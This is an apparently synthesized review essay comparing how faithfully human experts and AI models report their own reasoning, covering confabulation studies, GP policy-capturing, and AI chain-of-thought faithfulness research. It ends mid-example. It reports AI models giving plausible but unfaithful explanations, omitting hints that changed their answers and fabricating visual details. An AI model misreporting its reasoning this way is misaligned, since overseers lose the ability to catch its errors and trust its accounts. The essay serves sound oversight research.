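# Should oversight demand more faithful process accounts from AI than from human experts?

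## What it means to ask an expert or an AI how it reached an answer

Overseers review experts' answers and often ask how the experts reached them. A hospital reviews its radiologists' reports, and a court lets lawyers question an engineer about her method. AI systems now answer many of the same questions and also give accounts of their reasoning when asked. Accounts from both people and AI systems are often inaccurate. Overseers tolerate this in people, but there is disagreement about whether they should tolerate it in AI.

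Suppose a radiologist at a breast screening service reads a mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and recommends a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a little tissue for a laboratory to examine. In the report, the radiologist gives the reason as a small mass with an irregular edge. An AI model processes the same image, also recommends a biopsy, and returns the same reason in nearly the same words. Before anyone takes any tissue, the doctor who runs the service has to decide how much to ask about each recommendation.

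Someone who asks how an expert or an AI reached an answer might want only a *justification*, meaning reasons that support the answer, however it was found. For example, a radiologist or an AI might justify suspecting cancer by pointing to a mass with irregular edges on an image, because such masses are often cancerous. A colleague can look at the image and agree or disagree, whether the reason came from a person or a machine.

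A *process account* is an expert's or AI's own statement of how it reached an answer, such as "I saw the irregular edge, and that is why I want a biopsy." This account can be false even if the mass does have an irregular edge that justifies a biopsy. The radiologist may have decided within a second of opening the image and found the edge afterwards. Or the model's answer may have depended on a line in the referral letter where the patient's doctor mentions that she suspects cancer.

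If the doctor wants more than the speaker's word, she needs a *verified account*, meaning a process account that someone has tested against other evidence and found to match what produced the answer. She could delete the line from the letter, run the model again and see whether the recommendation changes. *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), a paper on medical image models, describes a real test of this sort. Researchers gave a model that answers questions about chest X-rays a fake radiologist's opinion along with the image, then checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the opinion. A hospital can't make a radiologist forget the line, but it can show the same image to other radiologists without the letter.

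Experiments give some support to the suspicion about the radiologist. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer before any overt signs*, showed 23 breast specialists 200 mammograms for half a second each and asked them to rate how abnormal each looked. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the median specialist scored about 0.81 at telling images with cancer from normal ones. Some of the images came from women who developed cancer later but showed no visible sign of it at the time. For those images the median was about 0.56, barely above guessing, and Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021), in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, again found a weak signal. In an earlier experiment that Brennan and colleagues describe, radiologists could tell after a brief look that an image was abnormal, but did no better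 than chance when they had to mark where. These results don't prove that a radiologist with unlimited time decides in the first half-second, but they do mean that part of what influences her judgment may have no location in the image, so a report that names a location could leave it out.

### Faithful and plausible accounts

A process account is *faithful* if it matches what actually produced the answer. It is *plausible* if it sounds right to its audience, whether or not it is faithful. The distinction comes from research on language models, where Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complained in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that their colleagues kept conflating the two. Camburu, whose definition *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes, also warns against confusing a faithful explanation with a correct argument for the answer, since the correct argument exists independently of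 how any model decides.

An AI model's explanation can be plausible but unfaithful, as when it cites an irregular edge in an image the model never received. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, questions about images without the images. On average, the models described visual details more than 60% of the time, with no sign of doubt. When the researchers asked one of the models for diagnoses from medical images that did not exist, its answers leaned towards disease, including melanoma and heart attack. They also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray test. Without ever receiving an X-ray, it outscored radiologists on new questions by more than 10% on average, and some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

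The opposite case, a faithful account that sounds implausible, gets less attention. A radiologist who says "something about the whole picture bothered me, and I can't tell you where" may be giving an exactly faithful account, but a review panel would probably think it a poor one. Arithmetic offers a clearer example. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic looked inside the model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One path in the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the two combined to give 95. When asked how it had done this, the model described the method children learn at school, carrying the 1. That explanation was plausible but unfaithful, and a faithful one would have sounded very odd.

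So an overseer cannot tell whether an account is faithful by how convincing it is. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation measures only its plausibility, because people who understood the model well enough to grade the explanation would not need it. An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use it make better decisions because the better-looking explanations accompany the right answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. They worry most about courtrooms, where a judge might take at face value a plausible but unfaithful explanation of a prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend.

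No account short enough to read can be completely faithful, because it must leave something out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and ask whether an account is faithful enough for its use. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out requirements for a faithful account in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. Each step must matter to the answer, so that replacing the step with its opposite would change the answer. The answer must really depend on the stated reasoning, and the reasoning must disclose every critical cause, though it need not list every computation. They also ask for sound reasoning but concede that it is not strictly necessary. That seems right, because when a model reasons badly, a faithful account will show the bad reasoning, which an overseer would want to see.

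Even a verified account is uncertain. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, so they rely on proxies, each with its own assumptions. For example, deleting a line from a letter tests only that line's influence.

### Discovery and justification

There is an old argument that the doctor can ignore process accounts altogether. In *Experience and Prediction*, Reichenbach (1938) introduced the terms *context of discovery*, for how someone actually comes to an idea, and *context of justification*, for how that idea stands up when its author sets out the case for it. He observed that real thinking is vague, wanders and skips steps. A mathematician's published proof does not show how she found it. For Reichenbach, the theory of knowledge examines "a logical substitute rather than real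 processes", and the fact that nobody thought that way is no objection to the substitute.

The best-known example is the German chemist August Kekulé's account of how he arrived at the structure of benzene. At a celebration in Berlin in 1890, he said he had once dozed by the fire and seen chains of atoms twisting like snakes, until one seized its own tail. He woke with the idea that benzene's carbon atoms form a ring. In *It Began with a Daydream*, the historian Rocke (2015) dates the dream to early 1862, if it happened as Kekulé told it. Kekulé did not mention the dream in the January 1865 paper in which he announced the ring.

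The paper did contain an argument from isomers, which are different compounds made of the same atoms. When chemists replaced one of benzene's six hydrogen atoms with something else, they only ever found one resulting compound, and when they replaced two, they generally found three. A ring of six equal positions accounts for both numbers. Chemists could draw more than 200 structures that fitted benzene's formula, so picturing one did not show that it was correct. Rocke adds that in 1862 chemists wrongly believed benzene itself came in two forms, which would have ruled out the ring. Work in 1863 and 1864 corrected that error, which changed the evidence for the ring but not the dream, if there was one.

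Rocke thinks Kekulé was sincere, but notes that nobody can document a private mental event, or be sure that an old man remembered it correctly 28 years later. This uncertainty did not harm chemistry. Hafner's *August Kekule* (1979) quotes Kekulé urging chemists to learn to dream, and to beware of publishing their dreams before the intellect had examined them.

If an idea's merit does not depend on its origin, process accounts seem unnecessary in the screening service. The doctor needs to know whether the mass is there and what such masses tend to be. She does not need to know what went on in the radiologist or the model, and once the laboratory has examined the tissue, she will not even need the argument about the mass. This view treats people and machines alike without a separate argument for each. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, it became widely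 accepted in the nineteenth century, as scientists came to test hypotheses by their consequences.

The biopsy fits the pattern less neatly than benzene does. Kekulé's readers could take their time and examine the isomers themselves, but the doctor has to act before the laboratory reports, and sometimes there is little to examine. Brennan and colleagues cite studies of women whom radiologists called back because something felt wrong, although they could not say where. Those women went on to develop large, aggressive cancers at 1.4 to 6.6 times the rate of women who had not been called back. Such a hunch deserves attention, but the evidence for it is that this kind of reader, looking in this kind of way, tends to be right, which is a fact about the process. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bacon and Newton already held that following the right method helps to establish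 the result. Arabatzis, in *On the inextricability of the context of discovery*, argues that the context of discovery cannot be separated from the context of justification at all.

### What a language model produces

For a language model, "how it reached the answer" can refer to three different things. One is the computation itself. The model turns the words or images it receives into long lists of numbers, passes these through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a word, then repeats the procedure with that word added. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the numbers in the middle are called *activations*. Engineers can record and alter these numbers, but the numbers are not labelled with reasons, and Anthropic's method for translating them into text sometimes invents details.

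Many models also write a *chain of thought*, working text that comes before the final answer. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on AI in mobile networks, gives the standard formula:

p(t, y | x) = p(t | x) · p(y | x, t)

Given a question x, the model first generates working text t, then generates the answer y from both x and t. The text can therefore shape the answer, but it doesn't have to, because the probability of y given x and t could be the same whatever t contained.

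An explanation on request comes even later. After the model has recommended the biopsy, the doctor types "why?", and the model runs again with its own answer as part of the input. Eftekharizadeh (2026) stresses in *What Would Falsify It?* that this is a separate computation. Nothing guarantees that it draws on the activations that produced the answer, and the model could construct a plausible explanation from the answer alone.

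The chain of thought and the later explanation are both statements, so both can serve as process accounts. The activations are part of what an account has to match, not statements themselves. Some researchers blur this distinction. Of 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought that Barez and colleagues analysed, 217 relied on the text to show the model's internal reasoning.

### Stricter in what sense, and for whom

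Demanding "more" from the AI could mean several things. The doctor might require greater accuracy, accepting a radiologist's accounts if they usually name the deciding feature but insisting that the model's do so 95 times in 100. She might instead require the same accuracy of both but check only the model, using planted opinions and deleted lines. Or she might respond more severely to the model's failures, taking it out of service for a false account that would earn the radiologist an awkward conversation. A hospital can do one of these without the others, for example if it tests its model's accounts every week but does nothing about the failures.

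Who needs the account also matters. Another paper by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, lists some uses of an explanation: a person may want to dispute a decision, a developer to find a fault in the model, and a user to know how far to trust its advice. The patient in the screening case is close to the person with a dispute. She has a claim to reasons that she can understand and challenge, and a good justification may be all she wants. The overseer, who has thousands of other patients to think about, is closer to the developer. Suppose the model's answer depended on the line in the referral letter. This patient still gets the right recommendation, but the next woman with the same mass, whose doctor suspected nothing, may go home without a biopsy. A faithful account could have exposed the fault while the answers were still correct,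 and the dispute about oversight concerns this use of accounts to catch errors.

People disagree about whether an overseer should demand more faithful process accounts from an AI than from a human expert who does the same work. Supporters of the *single-standard view* think AI should not have to explain itself more faithfully than human experts do. They argue that overseers can check the answers directly, by seeing how they turn out or by asking for something like a formal proof, and that this is enough for both. Supporters of the *stricter-standard view* think AI should have to give more faithful, or better verified, process accounts than human experts. They point out that AI systems are new and often lack a history of checked answers, that one system may make decisions for millions of people, that its training may have given it reasons to mislead, and that engineers can inspect its internal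 workings.

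## How accurately human experts report their own reasoning

Psychologists have tested people's accounts of their own reasoning since at least the 1930s, usually by changing something that affects a decision and then asking people what affected it. People often get this wrong, but how often depends on the task and on how the researcher asks. The best-known experiments tested shoppers and students on choices that hardly mattered to them. Less famous studies of doctors and stockbrokers show experts doing somewhat better.

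### Stockings and swapped photographs

Much of the modern debate goes back to *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which reviewed older experiments and added several new ones. In one, interviewers posing as market researchers asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. When asked why, nobody mentioned position, and when asked directly whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

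Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment in which the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling and asked people to tie them together. The cords were too far apart to reach one while holding the other. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint when he questioned them. Some people had also seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that he knew from other trials didn't help. All of these people said the useless hint had helped them and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

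Nisbett and Wilson think that when people are asked for their reasons, they work out what would plausibly cause such a response, much as an outsider would, rather than looking inward. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this in an experiment where women read a long job application from a would-be counsellor and judged her. The researchers varied five facts about the applicant between versions, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. They measured each fact's effect by comparing judgments across versions, and asked the women what effect they thought it had had.

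When the readers judged the applicant's intelligence, reported and real effects correlated at 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. For how much they liked her, the correlation was -0.31. Other people, given only a brief description of each fact and not the application, guessed the effects about as well as the readers reported them, with a correlation of 0.98 for intelligence. Critics who later reanalysed the data found signs that the readers had some access to their own reasons. Even so, the comparison suggests that a good test of an expert's process account is whether it is more accurate than a colleague's guess.

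Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge the limits of their experiments. They chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The experiments also can't show that people could never report accurately, for example if someone interrupted them mid-decision or coached them first.

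The stocking experiment shows an influence on the group, but any particular shopper might have chosen the right-hand pair anyway. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to test individuals' explanations. They showed each of 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, after the person pointed to a face, the experimenter used a hidden copy and sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

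People noticed 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Including everyone who said afterwards that they had noticed something raises the figure to at most 26%. People were no more likely to notice a swap when the two faces looked different than when they looked alike. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% said they would spot such a swap if someone tried it on them.

Independent raters found the same levels of confidence, detail and emotion in the reasons people gave for swapped faces as in the reasons they gave for faces they had really chosen. Some of the reasons for swapped faces must have been false, because people cited a feature that only the swapped-in face had. For example, a person who had picked a blonde woman explained the choice by her dark hair. This is *confabulation*, a sincere but false account of one's own reasons. Other people gave reasons that fitted only the original face,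 such as a smile when the woman in the photo they were holding looked solemn, so they had kept some memory of their real choice.

*Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) describes the same effect with jam and tea instead of faces. People tasted or smelled their supposed choice again before explaining it, yet they detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when cinnamon-apple jam was swapped with bitter grapefruit.

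The researchers had no way to check the reasons people gave for ordinary choices, where nothing had been swapped, so the results do not show that such reasons are usually false. But an interviewer who had only the recordings could not have identified the false reasons by how confident or detailed they were.

### Comparing what experts say with what they do

Researchers often use *policy capturing* to test experts on their own kind of work. They fit a statistical model to many of an expert's decisions to estimate how much weight the expert gave each piece of information, then compare these weights with the ones the expert states. Evans, Harries and colleagues did this in 1993 for *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*, with 35 family doctors (GPs) around Plymouth, England, who decided whether to prescribe cholesterol-lowering drugs.

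Each GP saw 130 imaginary patients on a computer. Thirteen facts, or cues, described each patient, including cholesterol level, age, smoking, diabetes and family history of heart disease. The researchers generated the cues at random so that they hardly correlated with each other. If all the smokers had been old, nobody could have told whether a GP was responding to the smoking or the age. For each patient the GP marked how likely they were to prescribe, from 0% to 100%. The researchers then fitted this equation to each GP's ratings separately:

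rating = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₃x₁₃ + error

Each x is the value of one cue, such as the patient's age, and each b is the weight of that cue. Fitting the model finds the weights that bring the predicted ratings closest to the GP's real ones. The researchers put the weights on a common scale from -1 to 1, where a weight near 0 means the cue made little difference. They then asked the GP which way each cue had pushed the decision, and how strongly, from 0 to 10. If the GP's account is faithful, the cues with high stated weights should also have fitted weights far from 0.

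The GPs were right about the biggest influence, cholesterol. All 34 who answered said that higher cholesterol made them more likely to prescribe, and it had a statistically detectable effect for 31 of the 33 whose ratings the researchers could analyse. They were much less accurate about the other cues. Although 31 said that a family history of heart disease made them more likely to prescribe, it had a detectable effect for only seven. Diabetes received the same typical rating as family history, 7 out of 10, but had a detectable effect for 20. GPs who said they had ignored a cue usually had, but those who said they had used one may not have. Some of the cues they reported using may have had effects too small to detect in 130 cases, but the average fitted weight for family history was only 0.06, compared with 0.38 for cholesterol.

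Nineteen GPs said they were less likely to treat smokers, though smoking raises the risk of heart disease, and some asked why they should help people who wouldn't help themselves. The GPs therefore weren't just presenting themselves in a good light. The fitted weights confirmed that 11 GPs were less likely to treat smokers.

Harries (1995), in *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, reports more of this work, including decisions about migraine treatment and hormone replacement therapy. Stated and fitted weights correlated at between 0.66 and 0.69 on average for the three kinds of decision. She also collected earlier studies, some of experts and some of students, which reported average correlations from 0.2 to more than 0.8. When she used each GP's stated weights to predict their prescribing, the stated weights explained on average about half as much of the variation as the fitted weights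 did (21% compared with 42% for cholesterol, and 36% compared with 64% for migraine).

Harries tested and rejected two explanations, that the GPs understood their decisions but couldn't put that understanding into numbers, and that a simple equation misdescribed how they think. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), by some of the same researchers, suggests a third. Thirty GPs had to select which facts about each patient they wanted to see. The weights they stated resembled the pattern of what they had looked at, not of what had influenced them. The GPs may have been reporting their attention accurately and mistaking it for influence. A GP who says she considered the family history may well have read it and thought about it, then prescribed exactly as she would have without it. Similarly, the radiologist in the screening service might correctly remember examining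 the irregular edge but be wrong that it affected the decision.

Sometimes a doctor may have no settled policy to report. *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical* describes an experiment in which people chose which patient should receive a treatment and later endorsed a general policy that often conflicted with their choice. The researchers suspect that people form their preferences as they choose, based on the patients presented to them. If so, the policy they state afterwards is partly a new decision.

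Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, asked two stockbrokers to rate the growth potential of stocks from 11 factors. Both relied substantially on combinations of factors, so the effect of one depended on the value of another. A list of separate weights for each factor would omit these interactions, even if every weight was reasonable. A later study by Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman, *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making*, compared the weights brokers said they used with the weights fitted to their judgments. The longer a broker had been in the business, the less accurately he described his own weights. The sample was small, but the result fits an idea Harries discusses, that practice turns deliberate steps into automatic ones that people can no longer report.

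Nisbett and Wilson knew of several such studies of stockbrokers and clinical psychologists, almost all of which had found both serious discrepancies and some correspondence between what experts said and what they did. They attributed the correspondence to training, since a clinician can recite the rules she learned for interpreting a test score without observing herself. To test whether she knows more than those rules, they suggest asking her how a colleague weighs the same score and checking whether that answer predicts her own decisions just as well. Harries's GPs seem to have been partly reciting shared rules. On the cholesterol task, their stated policies agreed with each other more than their fitted policies did (0.62 against 0.46, where 1 is complete agreement).

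### Asking in a better way

Most of these experiments asked people to explain themselves afterward. In the 1980s the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that this is a poor method. According to Harries, their view was that people who look back forget some of what they thought and fill the gaps with guesses. People who think aloud while they work only have to report their thoughts, without interpreting them, and this may slow them down without changing how they think. An engineer who talks through a calculation as she does it can therefore give an overseer useful evidence.

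Ericsson and Simon accepted that thinking aloud fails for automatic processes and for recognition, where the answer arrives in a single step and there are no intermediate steps to report. This seriously limits its use with experts, because much of their skill seems to be pattern recognition. It would reveal little about how the breast specialists could rate a mammogram after half a second. Harries also cites an experiment in which thinking aloud made people worse at problems whose solutions come as a sudden insight.

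Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with swapped photographs, but for some of the choices a trained interviewer helped people describe how they had chosen. In this kind of interview, the interviewer takes a person back to a particular moment and asks what they saw, felt and did, but avoids asking "why?". With this help, people detected the swap in 80% of cases. This is strong evidence that much of the failure in the original experiment came from how people directed their attention and what the experimenter asked them. It is weaker evidence that people can accurately report their reasons, because someone can remember clearly which face she chose and what she noticed about it, and still be wrong about what made her prefer it.

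Doctors also say more about their reasoning when something prompts their memory. In *Understanding General Practitioners’ Antibiotic Prescribing Decisions in Out-of-Hours Primary Care*, 21 GPs watched video recordings of their own consultations and became aware that intuition, estimates and assumptions had influenced their decisions alongside objective criteria. These accounts are fuller and more candid than most, but they may not be more faithful, because the study did not check them against a model fitted to the GPs’ decisions.

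Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) attack the older evidence more directly in a review of research on unconscious influences. They argue that many experiments tested awareness badly, because the researchers asked too late, asked about the wrong thing or used measures too crude to detect what people knew. In the stocking study, one of their examples, if shoppers examine the pairs from left to right and switch to each new pair that seems no worse than the best so far, position affects the choice only through these comparisons. A shopper who says she chose the last pair because it seemed the best is then reporting the immediate cause, and she can honestly deny that she chose it for its position. Nisbett and Wilson had themselves suspected a habit of this sort. *Telling Just What We Know*, an article from 2025, also argues that sceptics have misread the stocking case, because they misidentify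 what introspection is supposed to be about.

This is a good objection to the claim that people have no access to their own reasoning, but it is less helpful to an overseer. A manager who wants to know why shoppers keep choosing the right-hand pair still won't find out by asking them, however honestly they describe their comparisons. The objection is also weaker against the studies of GPs, where the researchers asked about the cues they had varied, although only after the GP had finished all 130 cases.

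Newer work on ordinary choices is more encouraging. Adam Morris and colleagues studied people choosing between options with several attributes, such as homes that differ in price, size and location. They fitted models to the choices, much as in policy capturing, and found that people could often report accurately how much weight they had given each attribute. Such options have a short list of visible attributes, and people can think about each one deliberately. Even Nisbett and Wilson expected accurate reports under those conditions.

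People's accounts are fairly reliable when the influence is large and openly recognised as a reason, such as a high cholesterol level. They are also fairly reliable about deliberate steps, if someone asks at the time. Experts overstate how many lesser factors they use, and an overseer can expect a correlation of around 0.7 between the weights doctors say they give to factors and the weights fitted to their judgements. Accounts are least reliable for judgements made at a glance and for influences that nobody would think of as a reason, such as the order of the options. An overseer most needs to hear about these influences, because a colleague could have guessed the others.

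### Trusting experts whose accounts are poor

Experts' intuition can deserve trust even when they describe their reasoning imperfectly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, and Gary Klein, who studied how skilled people such as firefighters make decisions under pressure, found that they largely agreed on when it does. The expert's environment must be regular enough that the available cues indicate what will happen, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein give no weight to how sure the expert feels, because people can be very confident in judgements that have no basis.

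In one of their examples, nurses in intensive care units for newborns could tell that a premature baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. When researchers questioned them closely about particular babies, they identified a set of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A hospital that waited for a good process account before acting on the nurses' warnings would have delayed treatment when the babies most needed it.

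Stock picking is the opposite case. Kahneman and Klein doubt that anyone can use public information to predict how a particular share will perform, because the price would already reflect that information. A broker could therefore describe perfectly how he weighs each piece of information and still deserve no trust as a forecaster.

So trust in an expert can rest mostly on the conditions in which she learned, rather than on what she says about herself. Supporters of the single-standard view use this point to argue for treating AI the same way. But some experts learn in better conditions than others. In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman contrasts anaesthetists, who quickly see the effects of what they do, with radiologists, who get little information about whether their diagnoses were right or what they missed. A screening service can supply some of that feedback by sending its radiologists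 every biopsy result and telling them about cancers that appear later in women they had cleared. That would probably do more to justify trust in their judgement than asking them for longer explanations of each recommendation.

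## How accurately AI systems report their own reasoning

Researchers test AI models' accounts of their reasoning much as psychologists test people's, by changing something in a question and checking whether the account mentions it. This is easier with a model, because researchers can ask it the same question a hundred times, with and without one extra line, and it carries no memory from one run to the next. Much as with people, models' accounts contain real information about what drives their answers but often omit influences that an overseer would want to know about. Newer models also seem to write down less of their reasoning than older ones did.

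### Planting a hint

In a hint test, researchers ask a model a question, usually multiple choice, and then ask it again with a cue that points to one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, the cue probably made the difference, and a faithful account should mention it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Some of their cues were open, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured answer A, while others were in data attached to the question. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought mentioned it only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39% of the time.

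These figures are close to those from Maier's two-cord experiment, where fewer than a third of people mentioned the hint that helped them. But Maier's subjects may never have noticed the hint, whereas the models' hints were part of the prompt.

The test covers a single influence, which the researchers picked because they expected inaccurate reports, as Nisbett and Wilson did with their stockings, so a score of 25% doesn't mean that three quarters of a model's accounts are false. Models also sometimes change their answers randomly between runs, so a few of the apparent omissions may be cases where the cue had no effect. OpenAI runs similar tests on its own models, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with that model, leaves out results where the cue had a detectable effect in fewer than 10% of cases.

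A bigger problem is that simple hints sway newer models less often, and when a model keeps its original answer, researchers can't test whether it discloses a hint's influence. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem and quotes Anthropic's statement, in its report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, that the company had no viable dedicated test for faithful reasoning. If a new model rarely hides its use of hints, that may be because it rarely uses them.

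Hints can also be too easy to use. A model can copy an answer from a professor's remark without working anything out, so it doesn't need to write about the remark. In 2025 METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, repeated the experiment with more complex clues, which the models could use only by reasoning through several steps. The chains of thought then nearly always showed the model using the clue. This is because a model does a limited amount of computation for each word it produces, so on a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does with long division.

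METR's result depends on how hard the clue is to use, so it doesn't conflict with the earlier finding by Chen and colleagues that their models mentioned hints less often on harder questions. When a very hard question comes with an easy hint, the hint helps the model more, but using it requires no more written reasoning. An overseer can therefore expect a more faithful account from the chain of thought behind an engineering calculation than from one behind a biopsy recommendation, which a single line in a referral letter could change. Ericsson and Simon made a similar distinction for people, between deliberate steps and recognition.

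Another weakness of a plain hint test is that a model could pass it by listing everything in the question. To address this, Noah Siegel and colleagues (2025) inserted words into questions and checked whether the explanations from 75 models mentioned an insertion more often when it had shifted the answer. A model that mentions every insertion, or none, gets no credit. Larger and more capable models did consistently better. However, the inserted words can make the questions odd, and Mayne and colleagues object that a model's behaviour on odd questions may be a poor guide to its behaviour on realistic ones.

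### Predicting the next answer

Mayne and colleagues start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in similar cases, a property researchers call *counterfactual simulatability*. If a model diagnoses heart disease and its explanation gives the patient's age as the deciding factor, a reader should expect a different answer for a younger patient with the same symptoms.

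They took 7,000 pairs of cases from seven public datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, the return of breast cancer, and whether an employee will soon quit. Most of the paired cases were real records that differed in at most two facts. One of 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered the first case and explained its answer. A second model, the predictor, then guessed how the first would answer the other case, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

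gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, it has gained 9 of a possible 30 points, so the score is 30%. A score of 100% would mean the explanations made prediction perfect, and a negative score would mean they made it worse.

All 18 models' explanations helped predict their answers, with scores from 11% to 37%. Scores varied widely by subject, averaging 43% across the models for diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas about which pedestrians a car should hit. Some of the shortfall comes from models that answer inconsistently, which makes their answers harder to predict. For two models, the researchers estimated that always picking the model's most likely answer would have scored 78% and 91%, while the real explanations scored about 35% for both. Better predictors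 might have scored higher with the same explanations.

They also repeated the test with explanations that a different company's model had written for the same answer. Nisbett and Bellows had made the same comparison in their job application study, where outsiders did about as well as the people who read the application. The AI models did slightly better than the outside models, even when the outside models were stronger. The GPT-5 family had the largest advantage, scoring 35.9% with its own explanations and 31.7% with others'. Google's Gemma 3 models had the smallest, at 35.0% against 33.2%. They were the only models in the study that don't reason in text before they answer, so they had no chain of thought to copy from.

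This is good evidence that models have some access to what drives their answers. But a score of 36% doesn't mean that the explanations revealed a third of the process, because an outside model's explanations, which are only guesses about another model's reasons, achieved most of that score. Most of the predictors' gain seems to come from a general sense of how such cases go, and the model's knowledge of itself accounts for the last few points.

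Some explanations made prediction worse. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it led all five of their predictors to the wrong guess, and this happened in about 5–15% of cases. The smallest models had the highest rates, and leading models of the time ranged from about 6% to 9%. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

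Most of the errors, unlike that example, did not look like hidden bias. When models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's education or occupation made a misleading explanation more likely, while changing their race or sex made no difference. The models seem to have had trouble describing how they used the facts relevant to the task. The GPs in Plymouth had a similar problem when they overstated the importance of family history.

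The researchers point out that their models had no obvious incentive to misreport, and that their score is an average. An average can help a doctor who runs a screening service choose between two models, but she can't use it to decide whether to believe the explanation attached to a particular mammogram.

### Stated and measured weights

*Self-Interpretability*, by Dillon Plunkett, Adam Morris and colleagues (2025), is the closest match to the studies of GPs. It is an AI version of Morris's studies of people choosing between homes. The researchers trained GPT-4o and a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, to choose between options such as flats, loans and holidays. Each kind of choice had its own random set of weights. For flats, a model might learn to give a lot of weight to natural light and very little to quiet surroundings. The training consisted only of example choices, with no description of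 the weights.

The researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute, and compared the answers with the weights inferred from the models' choices. The correlation was roughly 0.5, and further training in self-description raised it.

For the GPs, the correlation between stated and fitted weights was nearer 0.7. GPs can achieve part of that correlation by reciting what they all learned, so the higher figure doesn't show that doctors report their reasoning better than AI does. Plunkett and colleagues chose the weights at random, so describing what a sensible flat buyer wants would have scored about zero. A correlation of 0.5 under those conditions is stronger evidence of self-knowledge beyond what an outsider could guess than 0.7 under the GPs' conditions.

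The result doesn't show that AI reports its reasoning better either. The models had only just learned the weights, which were artificial, and a model may describe a newly trained preference more easily than one it learned from a large body of internet text. Both models were also much less capable than the best models of 2026. A fair comparison would give the same 130 imaginary patients to GPs and current models, fit the same equation to each set of ratings, and ask an outsider to guess the weights in both cases. It would still miss whatever the equation leaves out, such as the combinations of factors that Slovic's stockbrokers relied on.

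### When the measures disagree

Anyone who requires a faithful account has to choose a test of faithfulness, and different tests can rank the same two accounts in opposite orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove this for three common measures in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They studied explanations that score or highlight parts of a model's input, but the same problem applies to a model's own statements.

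Two of their measures can be written as follows, where the model's score is how strongly it supports its answer:

sufficiency = score on the full input − score on the cited parts alone

comprehensiveness = score on the full input − score with the cited parts deleted

A faithful explanation should have low sufficiency, meaning that the model's confidence in its answer drops little when it is given only the parts the explanation cites. It should also have high comprehensiveness, meaning that confidence drops a lot when those parts are removed.

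Suppose the screening model gives a biopsy a score of 0.9. The referral letter mentions the doctor's suspicion of cancer twice, and the image shows an irregular edge. One explanation cites the first mention in the letter and another cites the edge. Given only the first mention, the model scores the biopsy at 0.7, and given only the edge it scores it at 0.5. The explanation that cites the letter is therefore better on sufficiency (a drop of 0.2 against 0.4). But deleting the first mention leaves the score at 0.9, because the second gives the model the same information, while deleting the edge lowers it to 0.7. The explanation that cites the edge is therefore better on comprehensiveness (a drop of 0.2 against 0).

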